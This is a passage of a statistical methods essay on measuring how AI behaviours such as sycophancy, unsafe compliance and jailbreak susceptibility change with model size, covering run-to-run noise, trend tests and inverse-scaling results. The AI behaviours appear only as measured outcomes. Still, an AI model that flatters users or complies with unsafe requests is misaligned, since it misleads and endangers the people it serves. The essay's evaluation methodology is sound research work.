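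On 5 of the 14 tests, the spread between runs is larger than the error from the choice of questions when both are expressed in the same units. Madaan and colleagues note that the spread is generally well below the 95% confidence interval for a single model, but they compare one standard deviation with the half-width of the interval, which is almost two standard errors. The spread could be somewhat larger in practice, because runs normally differ in data order as well.

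The Pythia models with ten runs per size come from *PolyPythias*, in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in starting values and data order. Average accuracy was stable across the runs at each size, with two exceptions. But on several of the harder tests, stable accuracy means little because all five sizes did no better than guessing.

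The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.5. If a test has four options and the models choose each about equally often, two runs with this kappa give the same answer to about five questions in eight. Their average scores can still match because the differences cancel out over many questions. The differences are much less likely to cancel out in a behavioral score based on a few dozen prompts.

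Measures of gender bias varied widely between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests were unreliable, with too few questions or poorly written ones, and that the models' actual biases differed less than their scores did. Either source of variation would make a single-run point on a scaling plot noisy. A better test would reduce the noise from the questions, but only more runs would reduce the noise from real differences between models.

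The two exceptions on accuracy were both 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked. Anyone who had trained only one model at that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier, and it would have been at the end of the series, where an outlier tilts the line most. Loss spikes show up in training logs, so such runs are easier to spot when developers publish their logs.

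An average score can also vary little between runs while one of its components varies much more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training a model on artificial sequences before ordinary text improves its performance. Over three seeds, the gain in average score stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. With only one run, the researchers could have reported either a small harm or a small benefit on the grammar test.

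### Skills that some runs learn and others don't

A standard deviation is a good summary if results cluster around one value. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where the results often did not. At each size, they trained 200 small models from scratch to add numbers and 250 to count from one number to another, then tested them on longer sequences than those in training. At many sizes the distribution of results had two peaks, because some runs had learned a method that worked on longer sequences and others had not.

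The researchers then drew scaling curves the usual way, with one run per size. On the counting task, the curve for one seed rose smoothly while the curve for another jumped abruptly. These two were the most extreme of 250, so they exaggerate the typical difference. But sharing a seed doesn't make models of different sizes meaningfully alike, so each curve is effectively a random draw of one run per size, as in an ordinary model series. Across all the addition runs, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size, even where the most common result jumped.

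Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four model sizes, and a researcher trains one model at each size. The underlying trend is a straight line, but 54% of such studies would show a single sudden jump from failure to success, 8% would show no change, and the remaining 38% would show a reversal, with a larger model failing where a smaller one succeeded.

The same team tested larger models without doing complete training runs. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random values, then trained the model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this 80 times. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the scores again had two peaks. One group of models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. On the same mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter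 version consistently scored roughly at the guessing level or higher.

The two peaks remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so they were not just an effect of pass-or-fail scoring. The training losses of the 80 runs, however, formed a single smooth peak. Runs with similar losses can therefore differ in whether they have a particular skill. The experiment is only a rough stand-in for repeated pretraining, because all 80 models shared most of their original parameters.

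*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests a mechanism. It used the ten Pythia runs at each size to find when in training each model first solved a task, such as continuing a repeated sequence. The timing varied randomly between runs, and some of the smaller models never solved the task. All ten runs solved the repetition task at both 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models tended to solve it earlier.

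The jump coincided with changes in attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens the model uses. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the model just after the jump into the model just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. So a model may fail at the end of training because, by chance, it hasn't learned the pattern yet, and a longer run might have succeeded. However, each task consisted of a single prompt and was much simpler than deciding whether to contradict a user.

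### Repeated post-training

Post-training also adds noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so at least part of the variation was in how the model answered. They had already spent weeks building five new datasets in response to score differences smaller than this variation between seeds.

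Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If results follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 4.4 from three runs is compatible with a true value from 2.3 to 27.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also recognize that two scores close together and one far below look more like an occasional failure than a bell curve.

Safety measures also vary with the training seed. Fraser and colleagues tuned models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter model complied with 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, although random decoding may have contributed to the difference. The direction of the effect was consistent, since tuning made the models substantially more compliant in every case.

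In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, the closest of these studies to sycophancy, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in a question. They finetuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than MMLU scores did, and some biases were near zero with one seed but much stronger with another. The overall pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the finetuning data. If sycophancy is similar, repeating only the post-training will miss much of the noise.

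*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on 150 models, each with 1 billion parameters. The researchers attribute 49% of the variance in refusal rate to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

Some behaviors are less noisy. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared models tuned with different learning schedules and found that the largest difference between their scores kept shrinking as the evaluation sample grew. If training-run variance were large, the difference would have stopped shrinking at some point, as it does in the table above. Most of the apparent difference between runs was therefore probably evaluation noise.

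Many studies still tune each model once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen tuning datasets, with one seed per combination, and found no clear relation between misalignment and size. The paper acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates do not include the full variation between tuning runs. That variation could easily hide a modest trend.

### Do larger models vary less?

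Most of the evidence from repeated pretraining comes from models far smaller than today's assistants, and none of these studies repeats a full pretraining run above 7 billion parameters. Larger models may be more consistent. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, while the smaller models' never did. The larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Pythia experiments also learned the tested skills more reliably.

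But these results may reflect the tasks more than model size. A task that every 410-million-parameter model solves leaves little room for variation, and a harder task might split 70-billion-parameter models in the same way. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues on English grammar, the larger models varied more. Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The 4.4-point standard deviation in the Greek experiment also came from a fairly large model, though from its tuning rather than its pretraining.

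Noise is probably greatest at sizes where a behavior is just becoming possible, which may be in the middle of a series. I would therefore not assume that noise shrinks as models grow, or that it is the same at every size.

### Resampling questions or models

Many papers estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample from the data with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the result. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The meaning of this interval depends on which kind of item the analyst resamples.

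Resampling questions shows how the slope might change if the same models were given a different test. For the six vision-language models in *SycoPhantasy*, the fall per tenfold increase in size is between about 11.3 and 11.7 points if the only uncertainty counted is from the choice of portraits. The interval based on the scatter of the six models is 7.0 to 15.9, more than twenty times as wide. The narrow interval is correct for those six models but is almost no help in predicting what another six would show. The same problem affects comparisons of sycophancy, where an interval can exclude zero if analysts resample questions but include it if they resample pairs of models.

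In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) pretrained eight small models, one of each size, and fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 40 results per task. An ordinary bootstrap of all 40 captured only the variation between fine-tuning seeds, so they switched to a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws eight sizes with replacement and then five results from each size drawn. The resulting intervals were considerably wider.

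Even resampling by model works poorly with very few sizes. With three, one resample in nine contains the same size three times and so can't determine a slope. For short series, the ordinary interval around a fitted line is usually safer, because its multiplier grows as the degrees of freedom shrink. If each model enters the fit as one point, the interval also includes training-run noise, because that noise contributes to the models' scatter around the line.

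### When each size has only one run

Researchers who test released models usually can't retrain them, but they can still get a rough idea of the noise.

If the developer has published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, researchers can estimate noise by testing the last several. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that, across benchmarks, the spread among a run's final checkpoints closely tracked the spread between runs with different starting values (R² of 0.82) or different data orders (0.86). R² is the share of variation in one quantity that a line based on the other accounts for. So if a benchmark's score fluctuates late in training, it probably also varies between runs. The method can miss a failed run, because its checkpoints may all have the same low score. It also doesn't measure noise from post-training.

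A second option is to calculate how much training-run noise it would take to explain the result. Suppose two models near a 50% rate differ by 8 points, with 1,000 prompts each. If runs of the same size have a standard deviation above 2.4 points, a gap of 8 is within the range chance would normally produce. The standard deviation across the ten 7-billion-parameter runs was below 2.4 points on every benchmark, but in the Greek experiment it was well above. So the gap is suggestive at best, and readers can judge it against the noise they think likely.

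For open models, researchers can also repeat the stages that take less compute. They can directly estimate post-training noise by tuning every base model with three seeds, and noise from wording by using several prompt templates. Both are usually better uses of effort than increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 10,000.

Training-run noise matters only if the claim goes beyond the models tested. A company choosing between two finished models will deploy those exact models, so it needs error bars that reflect how their behavior varies across its users' prompts. The claim that larger models are more sycophantic also covers models that nobody has trained yet, so its error bars should include training-run noise too.

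## Testing whether there is a trend at all

The weakest claim about a series of models is that size has some effect on the behavior, whatever the shape of the trend, and even this is hard to support with a short series. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tabulated reported trends for jailbreaks, sycophancy, deception and other risks, and most of the comparisons involve two to five sizes from one family.

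### Order alone

The simplest test uses only the order of the results, not the distances between them. If size has no effect, and the noise is independent and similar at every size, then every ordering of the results is equally likely. Three results have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orderings. One rises at every step and one falls at every step, so a monotone series occurs by chance one time in three. For n sizes the chance is 2/n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

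| Sizes | Possible orderings | Chance of a perfect order, either direction | Chance in a direction predicted beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 120 |
| 6 | 720 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 720 |

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. With three model sizes, a test based on order can't reach that level, even if the order is perfect. With four, it can only if the researchers committed to a direction in advance. With five, it can without that commitment, but only if the order is perfect.

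The calculation requires the noise to be about equally large at each size, though it doesn't have to follow a bell curve. If the noise is much larger for the largest of three models, that model's result will usually land well above or well below the other two, and the chance of a monotone series rises from one in three to about one in two. If the noise is much larger for the middle model, the chance falls toward zero.

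A longer series can be evidence of a trend even if some scores are out of order. The usual method is to count the pairs of models in which the larger one scores higher. Six sizes make 15 pairs, and in a perfect rise all 15 are in order. If one pair is out of order, the chance that a random ordering would be at least as consistent, in either direction, is 1 in 60. With two pairs out of order, it is 1 in 18. This is the exact test for Kendall's rank correlation, and software can do the counting for longer series. StatsDirect's *Kendall's Tau Distribution* works through a case with ten items, where 84,592 of the 3,628,800 possible orderings, or 2.3%, agree at least as well as the observed one.

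The six vision-language models from *SycoPhantasy* give weaker evidence of a trend on the order test than on the slope test. Two of them are the same size, which leaves 14 pairs to compare, and the larger model was less sycophantic in 12. If size and sycophancy were unrelated, the chance of an order at least that consistent in either direction would be 1 in 12, whereas the slope's p-value is 0.002. Most of the slope test's extra strength comes from the smallest model, whose rate of 22.3% is far above the rest. The order test uses only the fact that this rate is the highest of the six.

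Software can give badly wrong p-values for samples this small. The documentation for SciPy's *spearmanr*, a widely used function for another rank correlation, warns that its default p-value is accurate only for more than about 500 observations. In its example with six points, the default p-value is 0.072 and the exact one is 0.103. The error is worst when the order is perfect, because the default method converts the correlation into a t value, which is infinite when the correlation is exactly 1. The p-value then comes out as zero or nearly zero even for three sizes, where the correct value is one in three. For small samples, SciPy recommends a permutation test, which goes through the possible orderings.

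### A hundred behaviors, three sizes

Researchers with an automated test suite can easily measure 100 behaviors on the same three models. If size affected none of them, about 33 would still be monotone, roughly half rising and half falling. A paper could plot only these 33 without mentioning the other 67.

The actual number could be far from 33. If the noise in each behavior were independent, it would usually be between 24 and 43. But all 100 behaviors come from the same three models, and if one model is unusually agreeable, that may shift dozens of scores. So even 60 monotone behaviors out of 100 would be weaker evidence of real trends than they seem.

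The standard remedy for testing many behaviors is to require stronger evidence for each. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. For 100 behaviors the threshold becomes 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. A perfect order can meet this threshold only with at least seven sizes, and with seven its probability by chance is 1 in 2,520. Step-down corrections are slightly less strict. They limit the chance of any false alarm as Bonferroni does but have more power to detect real effects, which is why *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses one. In Holm's version, the analyst compares the smallest p-value with 5%/100, the next with 5%/99 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

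An order test on three model sizes can't produce a p-value below 1/3, so no correction for multiple comparisons can make its results significant. Even the looser methods, which allow a fixed share of false alarms, would find no significant trend in any of the 100 behaviors.

Testing new models helps more. The researchers can treat the 33 monotone behaviors as candidates, write down the direction of each, and test them on three sizes from a second family. If the trends were all due to chance, one candidate in six would repeat its order, leaving five or six. Testing a third family would leave about one. This assumes that the families' noise is independent, which is doubtful if one family was trained on another's outputs.

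### Testing the slope

The order test uses only the order of the values, not the distances between them. When the noise is a few points, a series that rises 10, 30, 50 is better evidence of a trend than one that rises 10, 10.1, 10.2, but the order test treats them the same. A slope test also uses the distances. It divides the fitted slope by its standard error and checks whether the result, called t, exceeds a critical value.

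For sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis, Canale gives a formula for the margin of error around the slope. Written for the tenfold slope, it is

margin = t × σ / √S, where S = R² × m(m + 1) / (12(m − 1))

Here m is the number of sizes, R is the range in tenfold steps, σ is the standard deviation of the results around the line, and t is the critical value for m − 2 degrees of freedom. The slope is significant if it is larger than the margin. The table assumes a hundredfold range (R = 2) and noise of 3 points. The middle columns apply if the analyst estimates the noise from the scatter of the same few points, and the last two apply if the noise is known beforehand.

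| Sizes | Critical t | Slope needed, noise estimated | Chance of detecting a true slope of 5 | Slope needed, noise known | Chance of detecting a true slope of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 27 | 15% | 4.2 | 65% |
| 4 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 30% | 3.9 | 70% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 44% | 3.7 | 75% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 56% | 3.5 | 80% |

For a trend across three sizes to be statistically significant, the behavior must change by 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, or 54 points from the smallest model to the largest. With six sizes, it must change by 5 percentage points per tenfold increase. The additional sizes estimate the slope slightly more precisely, which accounts for a factor of 1.2 in this difference, and the lower critical value accounts for the remaining factor of 4.6.

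The critical values (from Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution*) differ so much because they allow for bad estimates of the noise. With three points, the noise estimate depends on a single quantity, roughly how far the middle point sits from the line between the other two. Sometimes the three points happen to fall almost exactly in line, which makes the noise look tiny and an ordinary slope look very large by comparison. In about 8% of three-size studies, the estimated noise is less than a tenth of the true noise. With six sizes, this happens about once in 5,000 studies. The critical value for three sizes has to be 12.7 to keep these chance alignments from producing false trends more than 5% of the time.

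The same point applies to correlation coefficients, which many papers report instead of slopes. A correlation has to exceed 0.997 in magnitude to be significant with three sizes, 0.95 with four, 0.88 with five and 0.81 with six. In *SycoPhantasy*, Shah and colleagues tested six models and found correlations with log size of −0.96 and −0.74 for their two measures. The second would be overwhelming evidence in a sample of hundreds, but it is not significant with six models.

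Researchers can avoid most of this penalty if they have an independent estimate of the noise, for instance from repeated training runs. If they know that results scatter by 3 points, the critical value falls to 1.96, and the threshold for a trend across three sizes is only 4.2 points per tenfold increase in size. An estimate from just a few runs has its own limited degrees of freedom, so it lowers the threshold less. Three runs of one model give two degrees of freedom and a threshold of 9.1 points, while ten runs give nine and a threshold of 4.8.

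Knowing the noise also makes a screen of 100 behaviors feasible. With a Bonferroni correction, a slope from three sizes then has to exceed 7.4 points to be significant. If the noise is instead estimated from the same three points, the critical t is about 1,270, which no plausible data would reach.

The risk is that the outside estimate of the noise is too small. If the analyst assumes 3 points and the truth is 6, about a third of series with no trend will pass the test. An underestimate like this could easily happen when the estimate covers only random seeds but the models also differ in data, tuning or release date. The one real advantage of using the scatter around the line is that it includes those differences, at least partly.

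When the noise is known, a true slope exactly at the significance threshold gives a significant result only half the time. When the noise has to be estimated from the scatter, the true slope must be about 35 points for a study with three model sizes to have an 80% chance of a significant result, or about 7 points with six sizes.

Significant slopes from weak studies also tend to be exaggerated. Suppose the true slope is 2 points and the analyst has three model sizes and known noise of 3 points. Only estimates beyond 4.2 points are statistically significant, so every significant estimate is more than twice the true slope.

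### Four rates and one contrast

Toxicologists usually test for a trend with a contrast, which is a weighted sum of the group results with weights that add to zero. For four evenly spaced sizes, the weights for a straight line are −3, −1, 1 and 3. If all four results are equal, the contrast is zero whatever their value, because the weights cancel.

Suppose four models show a behavior on 42%, 47%, 46% and 55% of prompts. With weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3, the contrast is −126 − 47 + 46 + 165 = 38. If each rate has a standard error of 3 points, the contrast has a standard error of 3 × √(9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 13.4, so z = 2.8, above the critical value of 1.96. If each standard error is 6 points, z is 1.4 and the trend isn't significant. Whether the trend is significant can therefore depend on where the noise estimate comes from.

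| Treatment of noise | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only, 1,000 per model (1.6 points) | z = 5.4 | below 0.000001 |
| Known standard error of 3 points | z = 2.8 | 0.005 |
| Known standard error of 6 points | z = 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Estimated from the scatter around the line (2.9 points) | t = 2.9 | 0.10 |
| Order alone, five of six pairs rising | | 0.33 |

The second and fourth rows use nearly the same amount of noise, but their p-values differ by a factor of 20 only because the analyst knows the noise level more precisely in one than in the other. The test in the first row is pseudoreplication if the claim is about model size in general.

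### Tests from toxicology

The Cochran–Armitage test is a contrast for yes-or-no outcomes such as tumors. The analyst gives each group a score, usually its dose, and checks whether the share of affected animals rises with the score. The test uses the same noise formula as the one for prompts, so it assumes that the animals are independent. For lung tumors in the cumene mice, using the actual concentrations as scores gives a z of 8.2.

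This test produces the first row of the table above when it is applied to a model series, with prompts in place of animals. It is more appropriate when all the data come from one model and the dose is something about the prompt. *LatentMD* (2026) uses it this way, to test whether a formatting error in Markdown text becomes more common over four levels of nesting. The results also show that a trend statistic conveys little about shape. Qwen3-32B had error rates of 67%, 30%, 36% and 62%. These vary widely, but the first and last are close, and z is only −0.95. Qwen3-7B had rates of 54%, 13%, 47% and 53%. Its z is 3.2, a highly significant rise, even though the error was slightly less common at the last level than at the first. The low rate at the second level produces the whole effect. The test therefore needs a plot alongside it, and a dip like either of these calls for a separate test for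 reversals.

The result of a trend test also depends on the scores assigned to the model sizes. With raw parameter counts as scores, a test on models of 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters mostly compares the largest model with the rest, while logarithms space the four sizes evenly. Peddada and Kissling (2005), in *A Survival-Adjusted Quantal-Response Test for Analysis of Tumor Incidence Rates*, note that the Cochran–Armitage test has reasonable power when the response is linear in dose but may have too little when it isn't. *A modified Armitage test* (2020) addresses this by running three versions together, using the dose, its rank and its logarithm as scores, and adjusting for the multiple tests. Researchers who are unsure which scale to use for model size could do the same.

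The **Jonckheere–Terpstra test** extends the pair-counting test to groups with several observations each. Terpstra introduced it in 1952 in *The Asymptotic Normality and Consistency of Kendall's Test Against Trend*, and Aimable Jonckheere described the same test in 1954. The analyst takes every pair of observations from different groups and counts how often the one from the higher group is larger. With one observation per group, the test is the same as the order test described earlier.

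Repeated training runs make the test much stronger. With two runs at each of three sizes, there are 90 ways to distribute six ranked results among the sizes. Only two of them show a perfect trend, with every result rising or falling from one size to the next. If size has no effect, the chance of a perfect trend therefore falls from 1 in 3 with single runs to 1 in 45. With three runs at each size, it is 1 in 840. These figures require separate training runs, so testing each model twice with different prompts doesn't count.

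Testing several behaviors or subject areas is no substitute for more runs either. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) tests for a trend over three levels of a training setting and treats four domains as repeated blocks, which lets three levels reach significance in nine of ten comparisons. Three levels can be enough when the four blocks are independent. But if someone tested three model sizes in four domains, the same three models would appear in every block. A model that is unusual in one domain is likely to be unusual in the others, and in the extreme case, a rise in all four domains is no more evidence about size than a rise in one.

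**Williams.** David Williams's test, from the early 1970s, assumes that the response never reverses direction as the dose rises, and uses this assumption to reduce noise. *Williams Trend Test*, a manual page for the statistical package PMCMRplus, describes the steps. The analyst first averages any neighboring dose groups that are out of order, then compares the highest dose with the control and works downward until a comparison fails. In the invented series, the smallest model serves as the control. The two middle rates, 47% and 46%, are out of order, so both become 46.5%. The largest model differs from the smallest by 13 points. With a standard error of 3 points on each rate, that is 3.1 standard errors of the difference, which passes easily. The next comparison fails, because the difference is only 4.5 points, or 1.1 standard errors. By this test, only the largest model clearly differs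 from the smallest.

This answer is useful, but every comparison depends on the smallest model, and with one run per size, the estimate of noise has to come from elsewhere. The averaging step also erases any reversal. Toxicologists sometimes check for a trend before assuming a steady rise. *Effects of the PPARα Agonist and Widely Used Antihyperlipidemic Drug Gemfibrozil*, a rodent study of a cholesterol drug, used Jonckheere's test to decide whether to follow up with Williams's test or with one that doesn't make that assumption.

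### Choosing several shapes in advance

A straight-line contrast is best at detecting a straight-line trend. If a behavior appears only in the largest model, or levels off after the smallest, other weights would detect it more easily. Drug developers face the same uncertainty about the trend's shape when they choose doses, and many of them use MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedures and modeling), which tests for a trend and then fits a curve.

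Pinheiro, Bornkamp and colleagues (2013), in *Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models*, describe the testing half roughly as follows.

1. Before the trial, the team lists a few plausible shapes for the response, including a guess at any value that determines the shape, such as the dose that gives half the maximum effect.
2. For each shape, they work out the contrast with the best chance of detecting it. When every group is equally noisy, the weights are simply the shape's values minus their average.
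3. After the trial, they calculate a z for every contrast and keep the largest.
4. They compare it with a critical value that allows for the number of shapes and for how similar the shapes are.

Three reasonable candidate patterns for the four invented rates are a steady rise, a jump at the largest size, and a jump after the smallest size followed by a plateau.

| Shape | Weights | z with standard errors of 3 points |
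|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 2.8 |
| Late jump | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 2.9 |
| Early jump, then level | −3, 1, 1, 1 | 2.1 |

Testing three shapes gives three chances to find a trend, so the largest z has to pass a higher critical value. The two-sided value is about 2.3, compared with 1.96 for a single contrast and 2.4 under Bonferroni, which ignores the overlap between shapes. The late jump passes with a z of 2.9 and an adjusted p-value of about 0.01. The steady rise has almost the same z, 2.8, so the test supports the claim that there is a trend but hardly distinguishes between these two shapes. If the standard errors were 6 points, the largest z would be 1.4 and no shape would pass.

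The shapes have to be fixed before the data come in. Pinheiro and colleagues warn that recalculating the guesses from the results would seriously inflate the rate of false positives. A calculation for four sizes shows that an analyst who looks at the plot, picks the shape that fits best and tests it against 1.96 will find a "trend" in 28% of series that contain only noise. Someone who sees three level points and a high fourth one, and then tests for a late jump, is effectively doing this.

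*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) reports that European and US drug regulators have both endorsed MCP-Mod. It also warns that the method can lose a lot of power if none of the candidate shapes resembles the true one, and that the number of doses should limit the choice of candidates. With three model sizes, very few shapes can be distinguished, and a late jump looks nearly identical to a gentle upward curve. The method also needs an estimate of the noise at each dose. Drug trials get this from dozens of patients per group, but with one run per model size, it has to come from elsewhere.

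### When the test finds nothing

A non-significant result from a few sizes mostly reflects how few sizes were tested. In the earlier table, a test with three sizes misses a true slope of 5 points per tenfold increase in size 85% of the time when the noise is estimated from the scatter. That slope would take a behavior from 40% to 50% over a hundredfold range, which many people would consider important.

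The confidence interval for the slope is more informative than whether the test finds a significant trend. If the fitted slope is exactly zero and the noise is 3 points, the interval for three sizes runs from −27 to 27 points per tenfold increase in model size, so almost no slope can be ruled out. For six sizes it runs from −5 to 5. From that result, one could fairly conclude that a slope steeper than 5 points is unlikely, but not that size had no effect.

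Claiming that there is no meaningful trend requires an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that a meaningful trend exists. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest effect too small to matter. *Overcoming model uncertainty* (Hagemann and Möllenhoff, 2024) applies the idea to whole dose-response curves. The test assumes that two curves differ by at least the margin somewhere, and they count as equivalent only if the upper confidence bound on their largest difference is below the margin. For a trend across model sizes, the whole confidence interval for the slope must lie within the margin on either side of zero. With six sizes, a fitted slope of zero and a margin of 2 points per tenfold increase in size, the noise would have to be below about 1.2 points for the 95% interval to fit.

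A mixture of significant and non-significant results doesn't show that the groups differ. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, accuracy without supporting text fell significantly with the training setting in four of five Qwen models, but not in the 8-billion-parameter one, where the p-value was 0.06. That model's accuracy still fell by 1.7 points, compared with 3.6 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Showing that the 8-billion model is an exception would require a direct test of the difference between the two falls, because the separate p-values don't test that difference.

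Canale proposes a rule that distinguishes a lack of evidence for an effect from evidence that there is no effect. The rule uses an exponent that describes how fast the effort needed to correct a behavior grows with model size, where 1 means in proportion to size. A behavior gets one label if the interval for its exponent lies clearly below 1, another if it lies clearly above, a third if it fits inside a narrow band around 1, and "undetermined" otherwise. The intervals account for the number of behaviors tested. In a pilot on seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the estimated exponent for sycophancy was 0.89, and Canale classed the behavior as undetermined.

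## Trends that reverse between or beyond the sizes tested

Scaling is U-shaped when a score falls and then rises with model size, and inverted-U-shaped when it rises and then falls. A study of only a few sizes can miss the reversal if it occurs between two of them or above the largest. Even when the sizes tested capture the reversal, a test for a steady trend can miss it because the rise and fall cancel out. Noise can also make a trend appear to reverse.

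### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Researchers found some of the best-known reversals by following up trends that seemed to run in one direction. McKenzie and colleagues offered a $250,000 prize pool for tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants had to submit at least 300 examples and a plot of the results for OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They received 99 submissions over two rounds.

With that many entries, some would decline steadily by luck. The GPT-3 series had four sizes, so if size had no effect, about four of the 99 tasks (one in 24) would get worse at every step. Entrants could also drop unpromising ideas before submitting. As a safeguard, the organizers ran the tasks on model series that entrants couldn't use, including unreleased Anthropic models and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They also paid people to answer a sample of each winning task, because a task with a wrong answer key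 would almost certainly show inverse scaling. These people agreed with the key at least 98% of the time.

Eleven tasks won third prizes, and none qualified for a second prize or the grand prize. On most of the eleven, larger models did worse in the majority of model series. This agreement across series is much better evidence of the trend's direction than a single series could provide, but it covers only the sizes tested, up to 280 billion parameters.

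### The same tasks on PaLM

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the eleven tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM models. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. The numbers below are accuracies in percent, except for Prompt Injection, which is measured by loss, so lower is better.

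| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation QA (answer a question with "not" added) | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap (give a famous quotation a new ending) | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs (round to significant figures) | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens (judge whether an argument is valid) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
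| Hindsight Neglect (judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome) | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction (repeat a sentence, mistakes included) | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Redefine (use a symbol's new meaning) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown (choose the more informative fact) | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression (break a repeating pattern) | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
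| Prompt Injection (ignore a planted instruction) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra (calculate instead of copying an earlier answer) | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

Six tasks became U-shaped, four stayed inverse and one improved throughout. Wei and colleagues conclude that inverse scaling curves may not extend to larger models. The table supports this conclusion, but it is weaker evidence for the six U-shapes themselves, because either the decline or the recovery in each depends on a single model. For Negation QA, Memo Trap and Sig Figs, only the 540-billion-parameter model shows the recovery. For the other three, only the 1-billion-parameter model shows the initial decline. Google trained that model on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so it differs in the amount of training data as well as in size.

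From 62 to 540 billion parameters, scores recover by 9.2 points on Memo Trap, 11.0 on Negation QA and 33.1 on Sig Figs. Chance alone could plausibly produce rises that large if the results at each size had a standard deviation above 3.3, 4.0 and 11.9 points respectively. Repeated runs of other models have varied by 0.2 to more than 4 points, so the Sig Figs recovery is hard to dismiss as noise and the other two are less certain.

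Results from GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, match only some of the labels. McKenzie and colleagues report that it was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens, as a U-shape would suggest. But it did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap, where PaLM's scaling was U-shaped, and it did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM showed inverse scaling.

The labels also involve some judgment. Of the four tasks labeled inverse, only Redefine gets worse at every step. At 540 billion parameters, performance on Prompt Injection recovers about a quarter of its earlier loss and the task is labeled inverse, while performance on Memo Trap recovers about two fifths and the task is labeled U-shaped. One wrong number can also change a label. In an earlier version of the paper, Wei accidentally swapped the results at 62 billion parameters for Negation QA and Hindsight Neglect. With the swapped value, the Negation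 QA scores are 43.7, 46.3, 44.8 and 40.0, which do not form a U.

### How reversals arise

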